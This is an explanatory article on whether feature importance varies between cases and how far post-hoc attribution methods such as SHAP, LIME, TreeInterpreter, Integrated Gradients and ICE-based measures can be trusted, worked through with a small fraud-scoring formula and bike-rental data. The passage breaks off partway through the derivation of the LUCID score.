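# Does feature importance vary from case to case, and can post-hoc explanations of classifiers be trusted?

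## What it means for a feature to matter in one case

Feature importance measures how much a trained model relies on each of its inputs. A classifier is a trained model that assigns an item to a class, for example by labelling a payment fraudulent or legitimate. It usually computes a score, such as a probability of fraud, and a cut-off turns the score into a decision. The item is called a case (many papers say "instance"), and a feature is one input the model receives about the case, such as the amount of a payment.

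Global importance measures how much a model relies on a feature on average over many cases, while local importance measures how much the feature mattered for one prediction. A feature's local importance can differ between cases, as *Bayesian Importance of Features (BIF)* (2020) notes. The idea of local importance is older than the methods now in use. In *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, Friedman and Popescu (2008) proposed an importance score for each variable at every single prediction, which could then be averaged over a region or over all the data. Ten years later, in *Learning to Explain*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2018) wrote of "instancewise" selection and built artificial data to show the need for it. In those data, the label depends on either features 2 to 5 or features 6 to 9, according to the value of the first feature. A global list for such data has to include all nine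 features, although no single case needs more than five.

A few kinds of model are simple enough to read directly. For the rest, people mostly use post-hoc explanations, which a separate procedure computes after training without changing the model. An attribution is a post-hoc explanation that gives each feature a signed score for one prediction. The two best-known attribution methods are LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs around the case, and SHAP, which averages a feature's contribution over all the orders in which features can be added. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) treats attribution as a narrow problem, separate from interpretability, which it defines as how far a person can predict, audit or modify a model's behaviour from its structure alone. The distinction is useful because a list of scores for one payment could be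 correct and still leave the reader unable to guess what the model will do with the next one.

People want single-case explanations when they have to act on a single prediction. A fraud analyst reviewing an alert must decide about one payment, and the average importance of the amount over a million other payments is not much help. A person whom a bank has refused a loan wants a reason. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) point out in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* that Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives such applicants, under certain circumstances, a right to a clear and meaningful explanation. Their other example is a doctor who wants to know whether to trust a model's prediction of heart disease for one patient. Engineers also want single-case explanations to help them find mistakes in their own models. *Marginal Contribution Feature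 Importance* (2020) treats finding bugs as a use of global importance, which is reasonable for faults that affect every case, but a fault that appears only in certain cases may barely affect an average.

Whether to trust such explanations depends on three questions: whether the model's reliance on a feature varies from case to case, whether the explanation reports that reliance correctly (which researchers call faithfulness), and whether the explanation helps the person who has to decide. A yes to one doesn't imply a yes to the others. For example, a model's reliance may vary a great deal while the explanation misreports it, and an entirely faithful explanation may still not help an analyst.

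### A fraud score with two features

A very small model is enough to answer the question about reliance, at least in principle. Suppose a classifier scores payments by the formula

f = 0.1 + 0.1a + 0.6ad

where a = 1 for a large amount and a = 0 for a small one, and d = 1 if the payment comes from a new device and d = 0 if the customer has used the device before. Half of all payments are large and half come from a new device, independently of each other, so the four possible kinds of payment are equally common.

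| Payment | a | d | Score | Change in score if a switches | Change in score if d switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small amount, known device | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | +0.1 | 0 |
| Small amount, new device | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | +0.7 | 0 |
| Large amount, known device | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.1 | +0.6 |
| Large amount, new device | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | −0.7 | −0.6 |

The last column shows that changing the device moves the score by 0.6 when the amount is large and not at all when it is small. The formula is the same in both cases, with no retraining or randomness, so a feature's importance can vary from one payment to another within a single model.

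Averaging these sizes gives the device a global importance of 0.3, which is accurate for the model overall but is not the size of the device's effect on any single payment. The amount averages 0.4, so a global ranking puts it above the device. For a large payment from a known device, that order should be reversed, because switching the amount lowers the score by 0.1 while switching the device raises it by 0.6.

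In this table, how much a feature matters is how far the score moves when that feature changes and the other stays fixed. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) distinguishes a feature's effect (how a change in the feature changes the prediction) from its importance (how relevant it was for the prediction). In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2026) argue that variable importance has no ground truth because it has several definitions. The effect is the obvious choice for a formula with two switches, since anyone can compute it by hand and check it.

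### Interactions and additive models

The term 0.6ad is what makes the device's importance vary. It is an interaction: the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. Friedman and Popescu define it in just this way, and for two yes-or-no features the check takes one line. Take the effect of the device when the amount is large, subtract its effect when the amount is small, and see whether anything is left:

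(0.8 − 0.2) − (0.1 − 0.1) = 0.6

A model is additive if the interaction is zero for every pair and every larger group of features. Its output is then a sum of separate functions, one for each feature. The additive model f = 0.4a + 0.3d is useful to compare with the fraud score because its features have the same average effects, 0.4 for the amount and 0.3 for the device. Its four predictions are 0, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7, and switching the device changes the score by 0.3 whatever the amount.

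Whether a feature's importance varies from case to case depends on which output one looks at. Suppose the bank raises an alert whenever the additive score exceeds 0.5, and only the large payment from a new device triggers one. Switching away from the new device cancels the alert if the amount is large but changes nothing if the amount is small, so the alert has an interaction that the score lacks. Logistic regression, a standard classifier, raises the same problem because it is additive in log-odds, but a fixed step in log-odds moves a probability of 0.5 much further than a probability of 0.01. The fraud score with the product term is a safer example than most because the device does not change the score at a small amount, and no rescaling can make two equal scores differ.

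Friedman and Popescu warn that even a highly accurate model can contain substantial interactions that are absent from the process it imitates, especially when some features closely track others. This matters to someone who wants to learn about fraud, but not to someone who asks only whether the model's reliance on a feature varies, since the spurious interaction is part of the model.

Interactions of this size occur in models of real data. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, trained a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) to predict medical insurance charges and compared two quantities for each feature. The standalone effect is the average change in the prediction when one puts the feature's value from the case at hand into randomly drawn records. The in-context effect is the average change when one replaces only that feature's value in the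 case with randomly drawn values. If the feature enters the model additively, the two effects are equal. For smoking they differed widely, and the sign of the difference changed at a body-mass index of 30. Among smokers at or above that index, the rest of the record added about $7,200 to the standalone effect of smoking; among smokers below it, the rest of the record subtracted about $8,800. The figure for the higher-index group comes from only seven people, so the exact amount deserves little weight. But when Oh flipped each person's smoking status in the model, the resulting change in the prediction had a correlation of 0.96 with the in-context effect. Oh notes that this describes the fitted model and is not a causal claim about medical costs.

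Oh also sorts features by how they act in a case, and the fraud score illustrates two of these labels. Marking a randomly drawn payment as coming from a new device raises its score by 0.15 on average. In a large payment from a new device, replacing the device with a random one lowers the score by 0.3 on average, twice as much, so the device is "amplified" under Oh's rules. In a small payment from a new device, the same replacement doesn't change the score, and the device is "gated" because the small amount stops it from having an effect.

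### Three reasons why attributions differ between cases

Suppose an analyst sees only attributions, and the amount gets a high score for one payment and a low score for the next. If the model has interactions, it may be using the amount differently in the two cases. But attributions also differ between cases for two reasons unrelated to how the model uses a feature.

One reason a feature's score varies between cases is that the cases have different feature values. In the additive model f = 0.4a + 0.3d, the effect of the amount, a, is 0.4 for every payment. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) restate in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* that, for linear models with independent features, a feature's SHAP score is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. The average of a is 0.5, so a large payment gets 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) = +0.2 and a small one gets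 0.4 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.2. The scores have opposite signs even though the model treats the amount the same way in both cases.

These scores correctly measure how this amount changed the prediction compared with a typical amount, and a small payment lowered it. Readers go wrong when they take the scores as a measure of how sensitive the model is to the amount. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) gives the same warning about another attribution method, where an "important" variable may simply be the one whose value lies furthest from the chosen baseline.

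Interactions between features make comparisons across cases even more likely to mislead. Günther and colleagues imagine a doctor who sees a plot of SHAP scores for age, in which older patients have higher scores, and concludes that a given patient's predicted risk would rise with age. In one of their examples, the age scores of the patient and the fifty most similar patients seemed to rise with age, but when the researchers raised this patient's age in the model and kept everything else fixed, the prediction fell. The plot shows only the score for age, and in a model with interactions, changing age can also change the scores of all the other features.

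The remaining reason is the explanation method itself, which can add noise or depend on arbitrary choices. Exact SHAP scores are usually too expensive to compute, so the software estimates them from samples, and a second run draws different samples. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, give the example of a credit model that refuses an applicant with high confidence. They ran the same explanation procedure twice on the same model and the same applicant, and the two lists of the three most important features had no feature in common. Whatever separates those lists, it cannot be the model or the case. (Retraining is another matter. A retrained model may really rely on different features, and Hwang and colleagues measure that source of disagreement separately.)

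The effects of choices do not average out over repeated runs as noise does. For SHAP, someone must choose the background data, the cases from which it draws replacement values when it treats a feature as unknown. If nine in ten background payments are large, the average of a is 0.9, and the additive model's scores for the amount become +0.04 for a large payment and −0.36 for a small one, instead of +0.2 and −0.2. Sarpong and Commey conclude from a survey of such choices that no attribution method is free of assumptions. A method's own quality measures may also do little to reveal the effects of these choices. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compares SHAP and LIME on identical cases after sorting numerical features into bands, and judges changes in scores against each method's own sampling noise. LIME's scores changed, but the usual measure of how well its linear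 model fits the classifier near the case hardly did.

So only interactions make the model's use of a feature vary from case to case. Someone with access to the model can often tell the three reasons apart. They can explain the same case twice with the same settings to reveal the noise, then compare two cases that share the same value of the feature. Günther and colleagues explain that in an additive model, a feature's SHAP score depends only on that feature's value, so if exact scores against the same background data still differ, an interaction must be the cause.

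Conversely, equal scores do not show that the model uses the feature in the same way. Oh collected nearly 4,000 pairs of SHAP scores from random forests on four datasets, where the scores in each pair had the same sign and were within 10% of each other. Oh then labeled how the feature behind each score acted, and the labels differed in 45% to 57% of pairs, depending on the dataset. Those percentages depend partly on where Oh set the thresholds between labels, but individual examples show the difference without relying on thresholds. In a model of wine quality, alcohol had a SHAP score of 0.170 for one wine and 0.175 for another. It acted almost entirely on its own in one of the two, while the wine's remaining properties strengthened its effect in the other.

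## A small fraud score explained by four methods

The fraud score f = 0.1 + 0.1a + 0.6ad, where a marks a large amount and d a new device, illustrates what attribution methods compute and how accurate they are. Its mean over all payments is 0.30. Having only two features favors the methods, because everything can be calculated exactly, without sampling noise.

### SHAP

SHAP borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings. The players join the team one at a time, and each gets credit for the increase that follows its arrival. A player's share, the Shapley value, is the average of that credit over all orders of joining. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treated the features as the players and the expected prediction as the winnings. The SHAP score of feature i is

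φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here M is the number of features, the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and v(S) is the expected prediction when only the features in S are known. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. Two features have only two orderings, so each counts for half.

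Take a large payment from a new device, which scores 0.80. Someone who knows nothing about it expects 0.30. Someone who knows only that the amount is large expects (0.2 + 0.8)/2 = 0.50, and someone who knows only that the device is new expects (0.1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.45. If the amount comes first, it adds 0.20 and the device adds the remaining 0.30. If the device comes first, it adds 0.15 and the amount adds 0.35. The averages are 0.275 for the amount and 0.225 for the device. The same steps give the scores for the other payments:

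| Payment | v(amount) | v(device) | Prediction | SHAP score of amount | SHAP score of device | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, known device | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 | ½(−0.20 − 0.05) = −0.125 | ½(−0.15 + 0) = −0.075 | −0.20 |
| Small, new device | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.10 | ½(−0.20 − 0.35) = −0.275 | ½(0.15 + 0) = +0.075 | −0.20 |
| Large, known device | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.20 | ½(0.20 + 0.05) = +0.125 | ½(−0.15 − 0.30) = −0.225 | −0.10 |
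| Large, new device | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.80 | ½(0.20 + 0.35) = +0.275 | ½(0.15 + 0.30) = +0.225 | +0.50 |

Each sum equals the prediction minus 0.30, as it should.

SHAP does fairly well here. The device's score is three times as large for large payments as for small ones, so SHAP captures some of the real variation. In all four rows, the feature with the larger score is also the one that changes the prediction more when switched. But the device also gets a score for small payments, where switching it does nothing (a discrepancy that matters for the proofs discussed later). This happens because one of the two orders reveals the device before the amount, and a new device raises the expected prediction when the amount is unknown. With two features, a SHAP score is the midpoint of Oh's standalone and in-context effects (0.15 and 0 for the device in a small payment from a new device).

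The formula needs v for every subset of features, and the number of subsets doubles with each feature added. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at about 20 features, unless the model's structure allows a shortcut.

### LIME

LIME is a year older than SHAP and starts from a different idea: a complicated model may look nearly linear if one looks only at cases close to the one in question. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, look for the simple model g that minimises

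Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

The sum runs over artificial cases z, and the weight π(z) shrinks as z gets further from the case being explained. The penalty Ω keeps g short enough to read. In practice g is a linear model with a few features, and its slopes are the explanation.

The details matter more than the formula suggests. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, set out what the standard software does with a table of numerical features:

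1. It cuts each feature's range into bins, by default four, with equal numbers of training cases in each.
2. It creates artificial cases by picking a bin at random for each feature and then a value inside that bin.
3. It runs the classifier on every artificial case and records, for each feature, whether the artificial case falls in the same bin as the real one.
4. It gives each artificial case a weight that falls with the number of features whose bins differ.
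5. It fits a weighted linear model that predicts the classifier's output from the same-bin marks.

The explanation therefore depends only on which bins the case falls into. Two payments in the same bins get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise. Nearly identical payments can get completely different explanations if a bin boundary separates them.

The fraud score has nothing to bin, and the artificial payments are equally likely to be of any of the four kinds. Suppose first that the neighbourhood is so wide that all of them have the same weight. The slope for the amount is then the mean score of large payments minus the mean score of small ones, 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.4. The slope for the device is 0.45 − 0.15 = 0.3. The fitted line is

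g = −0.05 + 0.4a + 0.3d

and it is the same line whichever payment one wants to explain. (The software's marks record agreement with the case, so for a small payment it would show the amount's 0.4 with a minus sign.) All the variation between cases has disappeared. The line misses each of the four scores by 0.15, and for a small payment from a known device it gives an impossible fraud probability of −0.05. Even so, it accounts for 74% of the variance in the scores, which could easily pass for a decent fit.

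Equal weights would be a poor choice, but the default weights are not far from equal. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018) gives the weighting function's default width as 0.75 times the square root of the number of features, or about 1.06 for two features. In the formula that Garreau and von Luxburg give for the software, an artificial payment that differs from the case in k features has the weight exp(−k / (2 × 1.06²)). The weight is 1 for an exact match, 0.64 for one difference and 0.41 for two.

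For a payment from a new device, artificial payments from new devices then carry 1/(1 + 0.64) = 61% of the total weight. The slope for the amount is the weighted average of its true effects for the two kinds of device, 0.61 × 0.7 + 0.39 × 0.1 = 0.47. The table compares these slopes, calculated without the penalty, to the true change in the score when one feature goes from 0 to 1 and the other stays the same.

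| Payment | Amount: LIME slope | Amount: true effect | Device: LIME slope | Device: true effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, known device | 0.33 | 0.1 | 0.23 | 0 |
| Small, new device | 0.47 | 0.7 | 0.23 | 0 |
| Large, known device | 0.33 | 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.6 |
| Large, new device | 0.47 | 0.7 | 0.37 | 0.6 |

The slopes move in the right direction but show only about a fifth of the real variation. According to *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019), this happens because the software bins the data before sampling. Its artificial cases therefore resemble the whole population more than the neighbourhood of the case being explained, and only the weights pull the fit back towards that case.

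A narrower weighting function would fix this example. At a width of 0.3, the device's slope for a small payment from a new device drops to 0.002 and the amount's rises to 0.70, both almost exactly right. With many features, though, a narrow width requires many more artificial cases, because few of them fall close to the real one. If a model has 20 yes-or-no features like these, only about one random case in 50,000 differs from the real one in at most one feature. *Defining Locality* reports that narrower widths, tuned to each dataset, still gave a less faithful fit near the case than a method that draws its samples locally. Garreau and von Luxburg add that at certain widths a feature's slope can cancel to zero.

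LIME has stronger theoretical support on simpler models. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that, with enough samples, LIME's slopes for a linear model are proportional to the model's own coefficients, and that a feature the model never uses gets a slope of zero. For tree-based models, they find artefacts that may mislead. Ribeiro and colleagues themselves warn that no faithful linear explanation may exist if the model is highly non-linear even close to the case, and suggest showing the user an estimate of how well the explanation fits the model there.

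LIME and SHAP are closer relatives than they look. Lundberg and Lee prove that a LIME-style regression produces exact Shapley values if it has no penalty, uses the expected predictions v(S) as its data and gives a set of s known features the weight

(M − 1) / [ C(M, s) × s × (M − s) ]

where C(M, s) is the number of sets of that size. This is Kernel SHAP, the version that works for any model. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, which forces the fit to pass exactly through the mean and through the prediction. For the large payment from a new device, the two scores must therefore add up to 0.50. Alone, the amount is worth 0.20 and the device 0.15. Least squares shares the missing 0.15 equally between them, and the result is again 0.275 and 0.225.

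### TreeInterpreter and TreeSHAP

A decision tree sends each case down a path of yes-or-no splits to a final prediction. Every point on the path has a mean, the average outcome of the training cases that reached it. TreeInterpreter, a Python package, follows the case down the path and credits each change in the mean to the feature the tree just split on. Its PyPI description gives the formula as prediction = bias + feature contributions, where the bias is the mean at the top of the tree. For a random forest, it averages the contributions over the trees. Palczewska, Palczewski and colleagues published the same calculation for classification forests in *Interpreting random forest classification models using a feature contribution method* (2013), although Lundberg, Erion and colleagues later called the method an unpublished heuristic by a programmer named Saabas.

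A tree can represent the fraud score exactly in two ways. For the large payment from a new device they give

- amount first: 0.30 → 0.50 → 0.80, so the amount gets 0.20 and the device 0.30
- device first: 0.30 → 0.45 → 0.80, so the device gets 0.15 and the amount 0.35

The two trees return the same score for every possible payment, but TreeInterpreter ranks the features differently in each. It uses only the order in which the given tree splits on the features, while SHAP averages over both orders. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) makes this point in general. It also proves that, for yes-or-no features, the two methods would agree on an infinite forest of fully grown, completely random trees, because every order would appear equally often.

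The usual training procedure chooses the split that best separates the outcomes, rather than a random one. Here that is the amount, with group means of 0.10 and 0.50, against 0.15 and 0.45 for the device. On the resulting tree, TreeInterpreter therefore gives the amount the smaller score, even though switching the amount changes this prediction more. Lundberg and colleagues find the same bias against features near the top of a tree, and they consider it especially troubling because training chose those features first for how well they separate the outcomes. But TreeInterpreter isn't always the worse of the two methods. For a small payment from a new device, the amount-first tree reaches its prediction of 0.10 after splitting on the amount alone, so the device gets a score of exactly zero, which matches the effect of switching the device. The device-first tree would have given the device +0.15.

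TreeSHAP computes the average over all orders without going through them one by one. To find v(S) for a tree, we start at the top and follow the case's branch at each split on a feature in S. At any other split, we take both branches and average their results in proportion to the training cases in each. Doing this separately for every subset would be far too slow. TreeSHAP instead makes a single pass, tracking the proportion of subsets of each size that reach each leaf, so the computation grows with T × L × D² for T trees with at most L leaves and depth D. For both fraud-score trees, it gives 0.275 and 0.225. These values have no sampling noise, whereas Lundberg and colleagues estimate that getting low-noise answers from general-purpose sampling would have taken almost two days of processor time for their kidney-disease data.

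### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, developed Integrated Gradients for neural networks, where one can calculate the slope of the output with respect to every input. The slope at the case itself may mislead, because a network's output often flattens out: a feature may have pushed the score all the way up and have no slope left at the top. Integrated Gradients therefore starts from a reference input x′, the baseline, moves in a straight line to the case x, and adds up the slopes along the way:

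IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

The software approximates the integral with about 20 to 300 steps. The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

The fraud score's slope is 0.1 + 0.6d in a and 0.6a in d. Along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both features equal t. The amount's attribution is the average of 0.1 + 0.6t, which is 0.4, and the device's is the average of 0.6t, which is 0.3. They add up to 0.7, the difference between the scores at the two ends of the line, 0.8 and 0.1.

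Other baselines give quite different attributions for the same payment. With (1, 0) as the baseline, a large payment from a known device, only the device changes, so it gets the whole difference of 0.6 and the amount gets 0. With (0, 1), the amount gets 0.7 and the device gets 0. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline with a score near zero, such as a black image for an image classifier, though they add that this isn't enough to make a baseline good. Their advice doesn't determine which baseline to use here, because (0, 0) and (0, 1) share the lowest score, 0.1. Any feature that already has its baseline value gets zero, even if changing it would change the score a lot. With (0, 0) as the baseline, a large payment from a known device gets 0.1 for the amount and 0 for the device, although switching the device would add 0.6.

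Integrated gradients also depends on inputs that no payment can have. If the product term becomes 0.6a²d, all four payments keep their scores, because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, but from (0, 0) to (1, 1) the amount now gets 0.5 and the device 0.2. The difference comes entirely from how the formula behaves between 0 and 1, for example at a half-large amount from a half-new device. The SHAP scores would not change, because SHAP uses only the four real combinations. Integrated gradients cannot explain a decision tree, because the tree's output moves in jumps and its slope is zero almost everywhere.

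Integrated Gradients and the Shapley calculation can disagree even where both apply and share a baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), using the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives x₁ all the credit because x₁ is the smaller number along the straight line from baseline to input. The Shapley calculation changes one number at a time, and the output rises from 0 to 1 only when the second one changes. Averaging over both orders gives each number half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

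### Compared with what?

For the fraud score itself, SHAP gives 0.275 and 0.225 while Integrated Gradients gives 0.4 and 0.3, entirely because the two methods compare the payment with different reference payments. SHAP also returns 0.4 and 0.3 when its only background payment is (0, 0), and Integrated Gradients returns 0.275 and 0.225 when it starts from the average payment, (0.5, 0.5). Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement between two attribution methods can be informative about a model only if the methods share such choices.

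The background can also reverse a ranking. Suppose again that nine in ten background payments are large, as they might be at a bank for businesses, and that half still come from new devices. The expected score is now 0.46 for someone who knows nothing, 0.50 for someone who knows the amount and 0.73 for someone who knows the device. For the large payment from a new device, this gives

- amount: ½(0.04 + 0.07) = +0.055
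- device: ½(0.27 + 0.30) = +0.285

The amount ranked first with the original background. Neither ranking is a mistake. At a bank where nearly all payments are large, a large amount does little to set one apart, and an analyst there may well want to know that. But an analyst who doesn't know which background the software used can't tell which comparison the scores reflect.

A harder choice arises when features go together. To treat the device as unknown, one can draw a replacement from the whole population, whatever the amount (the "interventional" version), or only from payments with the same amount (the "conditional" version). In the fraud score the two features are independent, so the versions agree. Suppose instead that every large payment comes from a new device and every small one from a known device, with equal numbers of each. Three different models then make identical predictions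 for every payment that ever occurs, and SHAP explains the large payment like this:

| Model | Whole population: amount, device | Plausible values only: amount, device |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 + 0.1a + 0.6ad | +0.20, +0.15 | +0.175, +0.175 |
| 0.1 + 0.7a | +0.35, 0 | +0.175, +0.175 |
| 0.1 + 0.7d | 0, +0.35 | +0.175, +0.175 |

The second row supports drawing from the whole population. That model does not use the device, yet the conditional version gives the device half the credit because it always accompanies the amount. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum object to conditional scores for this reason, seeing it as a confusion of association with causation, and recommend the interventional version for almost every use.

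The same table also supports an argument against interventional scores. They differ between the models only because the calculation includes large payments from known devices and small payments from new ones, and neither kind exists. No training data constrained the models' outputs for these payments, so those outputs may be accidents of training, and an explanation based on them describes behaviour that nobody will see. Aas, Jullum and Løland, whom Sarpong and Commey also cite, take this side for risk management and warn that highly correlated features can get implausibly large scores.

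For someone who wants to know what the model relies on, the first argument seems stronger. If fraudsters changed their habits and a large payment came from a known device, the three models would score it 0.2, 0.8 and 0.1, but the conditional scores don't reveal this difference. Conditional scores suit someone who wants to know what prediction to expect given a feature's value. Both versions are called SHAP, which makes them easy to confuse in practice. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with conditional expectations, but then assume that the features are independent to make the calculation feasible, which in effect turns it into the interventional version. According to Sarpong and Commey, Sundararajan and Najmi counted four distinct "Shapley values" used to explain models, which disagree even on simple examples.

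### What SHAP's guarantees cover

Lundberg and Lee claim that SHAP has three properties. Local accuracy means that the scores and the mean prediction add up to the prediction. Missingness means that a feature absent from the input gets a score of zero. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature's contribution rises or stays the same whatever the other features are, its score does not fall. They prove that only Shapley values have all three among attributions that add up feature by feature.

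*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) points out that TreeInterpreter lacks consistency. Consider a mirror image of the fraud score, 0.1 + 0.1d + 0.6ad. An ordinary tree for this model splits on the device first, and the large payment from a new device follows the path 0.30 → 0.50 → 0.80, so the amount gets 0.30. Adding 0.2a to the model makes the amount matter more for every payment. The amount then becomes the better first split, and the path becomes 0.40 → 0.65 → 1.00. The amount's TreeInterpreter score drops from 0.30 to 0.25, while its SHAP score rises from 0.225 to 0.325.

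(The word has another meaning in Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, where consistency requires that cases with the same explanation also have the same prediction. SHAP meets this requirement because its scores add up to the prediction. LIME doesn't: with equal weights it fitted one line to four payments whose scores ranged from 0.1 to 0.8.)

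None of this makes an individual score correct. Adding up is a weak test, since +5.0 for the amount and −4.5 for the device would also total 0.50, and TreeInterpreter's scores add up too. The proof of uniqueness holds only after someone has decided what it means for a feature to be unknown, so both columns of the table with the three models have all three properties. Consistency compares two models on the same case. It does not guarantee anything about two payments under one model, which an analyst compares to ask whether the device mattered more this time, or about what would happen if the device changed.

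Lundberg and colleagues recover some of the information lost in a single score by extending TreeSHAP to split each feature's score into a main effect and half of each of its interactions with other features. For the small payment from a new device, the device's score of +0.075 is the sum of a main effect of +0.15 and a half share of −0.075. The other half of the interaction is in the amount's score. Adding both halves to the device's main effect gives zero, which is how much the device affects that payment's fraud score.

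## Bike rentals by the hour: measuring how importance changes

Flipping switches by hand is enough for the fraud score, but a model trained on real data needs a more general measure of importance. Such measures are often tested on the Bike Sharing data, which record hourly Capital Bikeshare rentals along with the weather and the calendar. *LUCID* (Wang, Katta and colleagues, 2026) used the 8,645 hourly records from 2011 to predict rentals from the hour, the temperature, the humidity, the season and whether it was a working day. The importance of temperature and humidity changed substantially over the day, while a global score gives each of them one number for all hours.

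Predicting a count is regression, but the measures also work for classifiers because they compare a model's numerical outputs, such as fraud probabilities, for slightly different inputs. For a classifier with many classes, they compare whole lists of probabilities. As before, the answer may depend on whether we use probabilities or log-odds.

### One curve per case

An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve shows how the prediction for one case would change if one feature took other values. For example, one can take 8 a.m. on a particular Tuesday, vary the temperature over its whole range while keeping every other feature fixed, and plot the model's predictions. Casalicchio, Molnar and Bischl (2018), in *Visualizing the Feature Importance for Black Box Models*, credit the idea to Goldstein and colleagues (2015). The more familiar partial dependence plot averages these curves over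 all cases, which can hide interactions. In the fraud score, the device's curve is flat at 0.1 for a small payment and climbs from 0.2 to 0.8 for a large one. The average of the two curves climbs from 0.15 to 0.45, which matches neither payment size.

If a model is additive in a feature, all the ICE curves for that feature have the same shape and differ only in height. Gkolemis, Dalamagas and colleagues (2023), in *RHALE*, measure departures from this by the standard deviation of the feature's slope across cases, which is zero when the feature has no interactions. They illustrate it with

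y = 0.2x₁ − 5x₂ + 10x₂·[x₃ > 0]

where the bracket equals 1 if x₃ is positive and 0 otherwise. Half the cases have a slope of −5 in x₂ and half have a slope of +5. The average curve is flat, as if x₂ didn't matter, but the standard deviation is 5.

ICE curves mislead when features are correlated, because they include combinations that never occur, such as a summer temperature in January. Gkolemis and colleagues built an example with two almost identical features, x₁ and x₃, and a formula whose sine term disappears for real cases with positive x₁. About five in six ICE curves still show a wave there, because they keep x₃ negative while x₁ moves above zero.

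### Scoring a case by the model's error

A data set with 8,645 records has 8,645 ICE curves for each feature, which is too many to look at. Casalicchio and colleagues get a number out of each curve by plotting the model's error instead of its prediction. For case i with true outcome yᵢ, they compute

ΔLᵢ(v) = L(f(v, xᵢ), yᵢ) − L(f(zᵢ, xᵢ), yᵢ)

where zᵢ is the feature's actual value, v is a replacement, xᵢ stands for the other features and L is the loss, such as the squared error. Plotting this against v gives the individual conditional importance (ICI) curve. Its average over the values v in the data is the local importance of the feature for that case. The average over all cases is permutation importance, a common global measure of how much the error rises when one shuffles a feature's values. ICI therefore splits a familiar global number into the contributions of single cases.

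They tested it on simulated data where x₁ has a slope of 11 and x₂ a slope of 1 when x₃ = 0, and the slopes are swapped when x₃ = 1. A random forest trained on 10,000 cases gave the two features almost the same global importance. When they averaged the local scores for each value of x₃, x₁ scored 152 and x₂ scored 1.4 in one group, while x₁ scored 1.3 and x₂ scored 151 in the other.

Because this importance is calculated from the error, it depends on the outcome as well as the model. The large payment from a new device scores 0.8. If it is fraudulent, its squared error is 0.04, and with a known device the error would be 0.64. Drawing the device at random gives an average error of 0.34, so the device's importance is +0.30. If the same payment is legitimate, the two errors swap and the importance is −0.30, even though the model relies on the device equally in both cases. Negative scores are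 common in practice. In a forest that predicted Boston house prices, the most important feature had a negative local score in 18 of 166 test cases. Error-based scores are useful to an engineer looking for mistakes, but they don't measure whether the model's reliance varies.

*Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (Bladen, Cutler and colleagues, 2024) introduces CLIQUE, a method that still uses the error but changes two details. It replaces the feature's value with each value in a fixed grid, usually 25 quantiles of the feature's distribution, which gives steadier scores than random draws. It also predicts each case with a model that was not trained on that case. If changing the feature cannot change the prediction for a case, the score is zero because every term in the average is zero.

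Bladen and colleagues tested CLIQUE, SHAP, LIME and ICI on a label that is 1 only if both v₁ and v₂ exceed −1/3. When v₂ is below −1/3, the label is 0 whatever the value of v₁, so v₁ should score zero. With each method's scores scaled so that the largest is 1, the average absolute score for v₁ there was 0.009 for CLIQUE, 0.232 for SHAP, 0.411 for LIME and 0.418 for ICI. The LIME result depends on the default neighbourhood, and they note that much narrower ones capture the local structure well. The ICI result is odd because the method's original formula changes only the feature in question, so it should give zero here, like CLIQUE. But Bladen and colleagues describe ICI as shuffling all the *other* features, which would explain the poor score. When Wang and colleagues shuffled only the feature itself in a similar test, the scores were nearly exact.

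CLIQUE also works on class probabilities. For a classifier that predicts where a lichen species grows, the importance of conifer age was practically zero at most of the colder sites and higher at the warmer ones. SHAP's scores also differed between the two groups of sites, but less clearly.

### LUCID

Wang and colleagues depart from these methods in two ways. LUCID (Local Understanding of Covariate Importance with conditional Density estimation) compares the new prediction with the original prediction instead of the true outcome, so it needs no outcomes and is never negative. It also draws replacements only from values that are plausible given the case's other features, so that a winter record gets winter temperatures. With squared loss, the score is

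LUCID = E[(f(Z′, x) − f(z, x))²]

where z is the feature's actual value, x stands for the other features, and Z′ is a random value from the feature's distribution among cases with the same x. Adding and subtracting the mean of f(Z′, x) inside the square splits the score into two parts:

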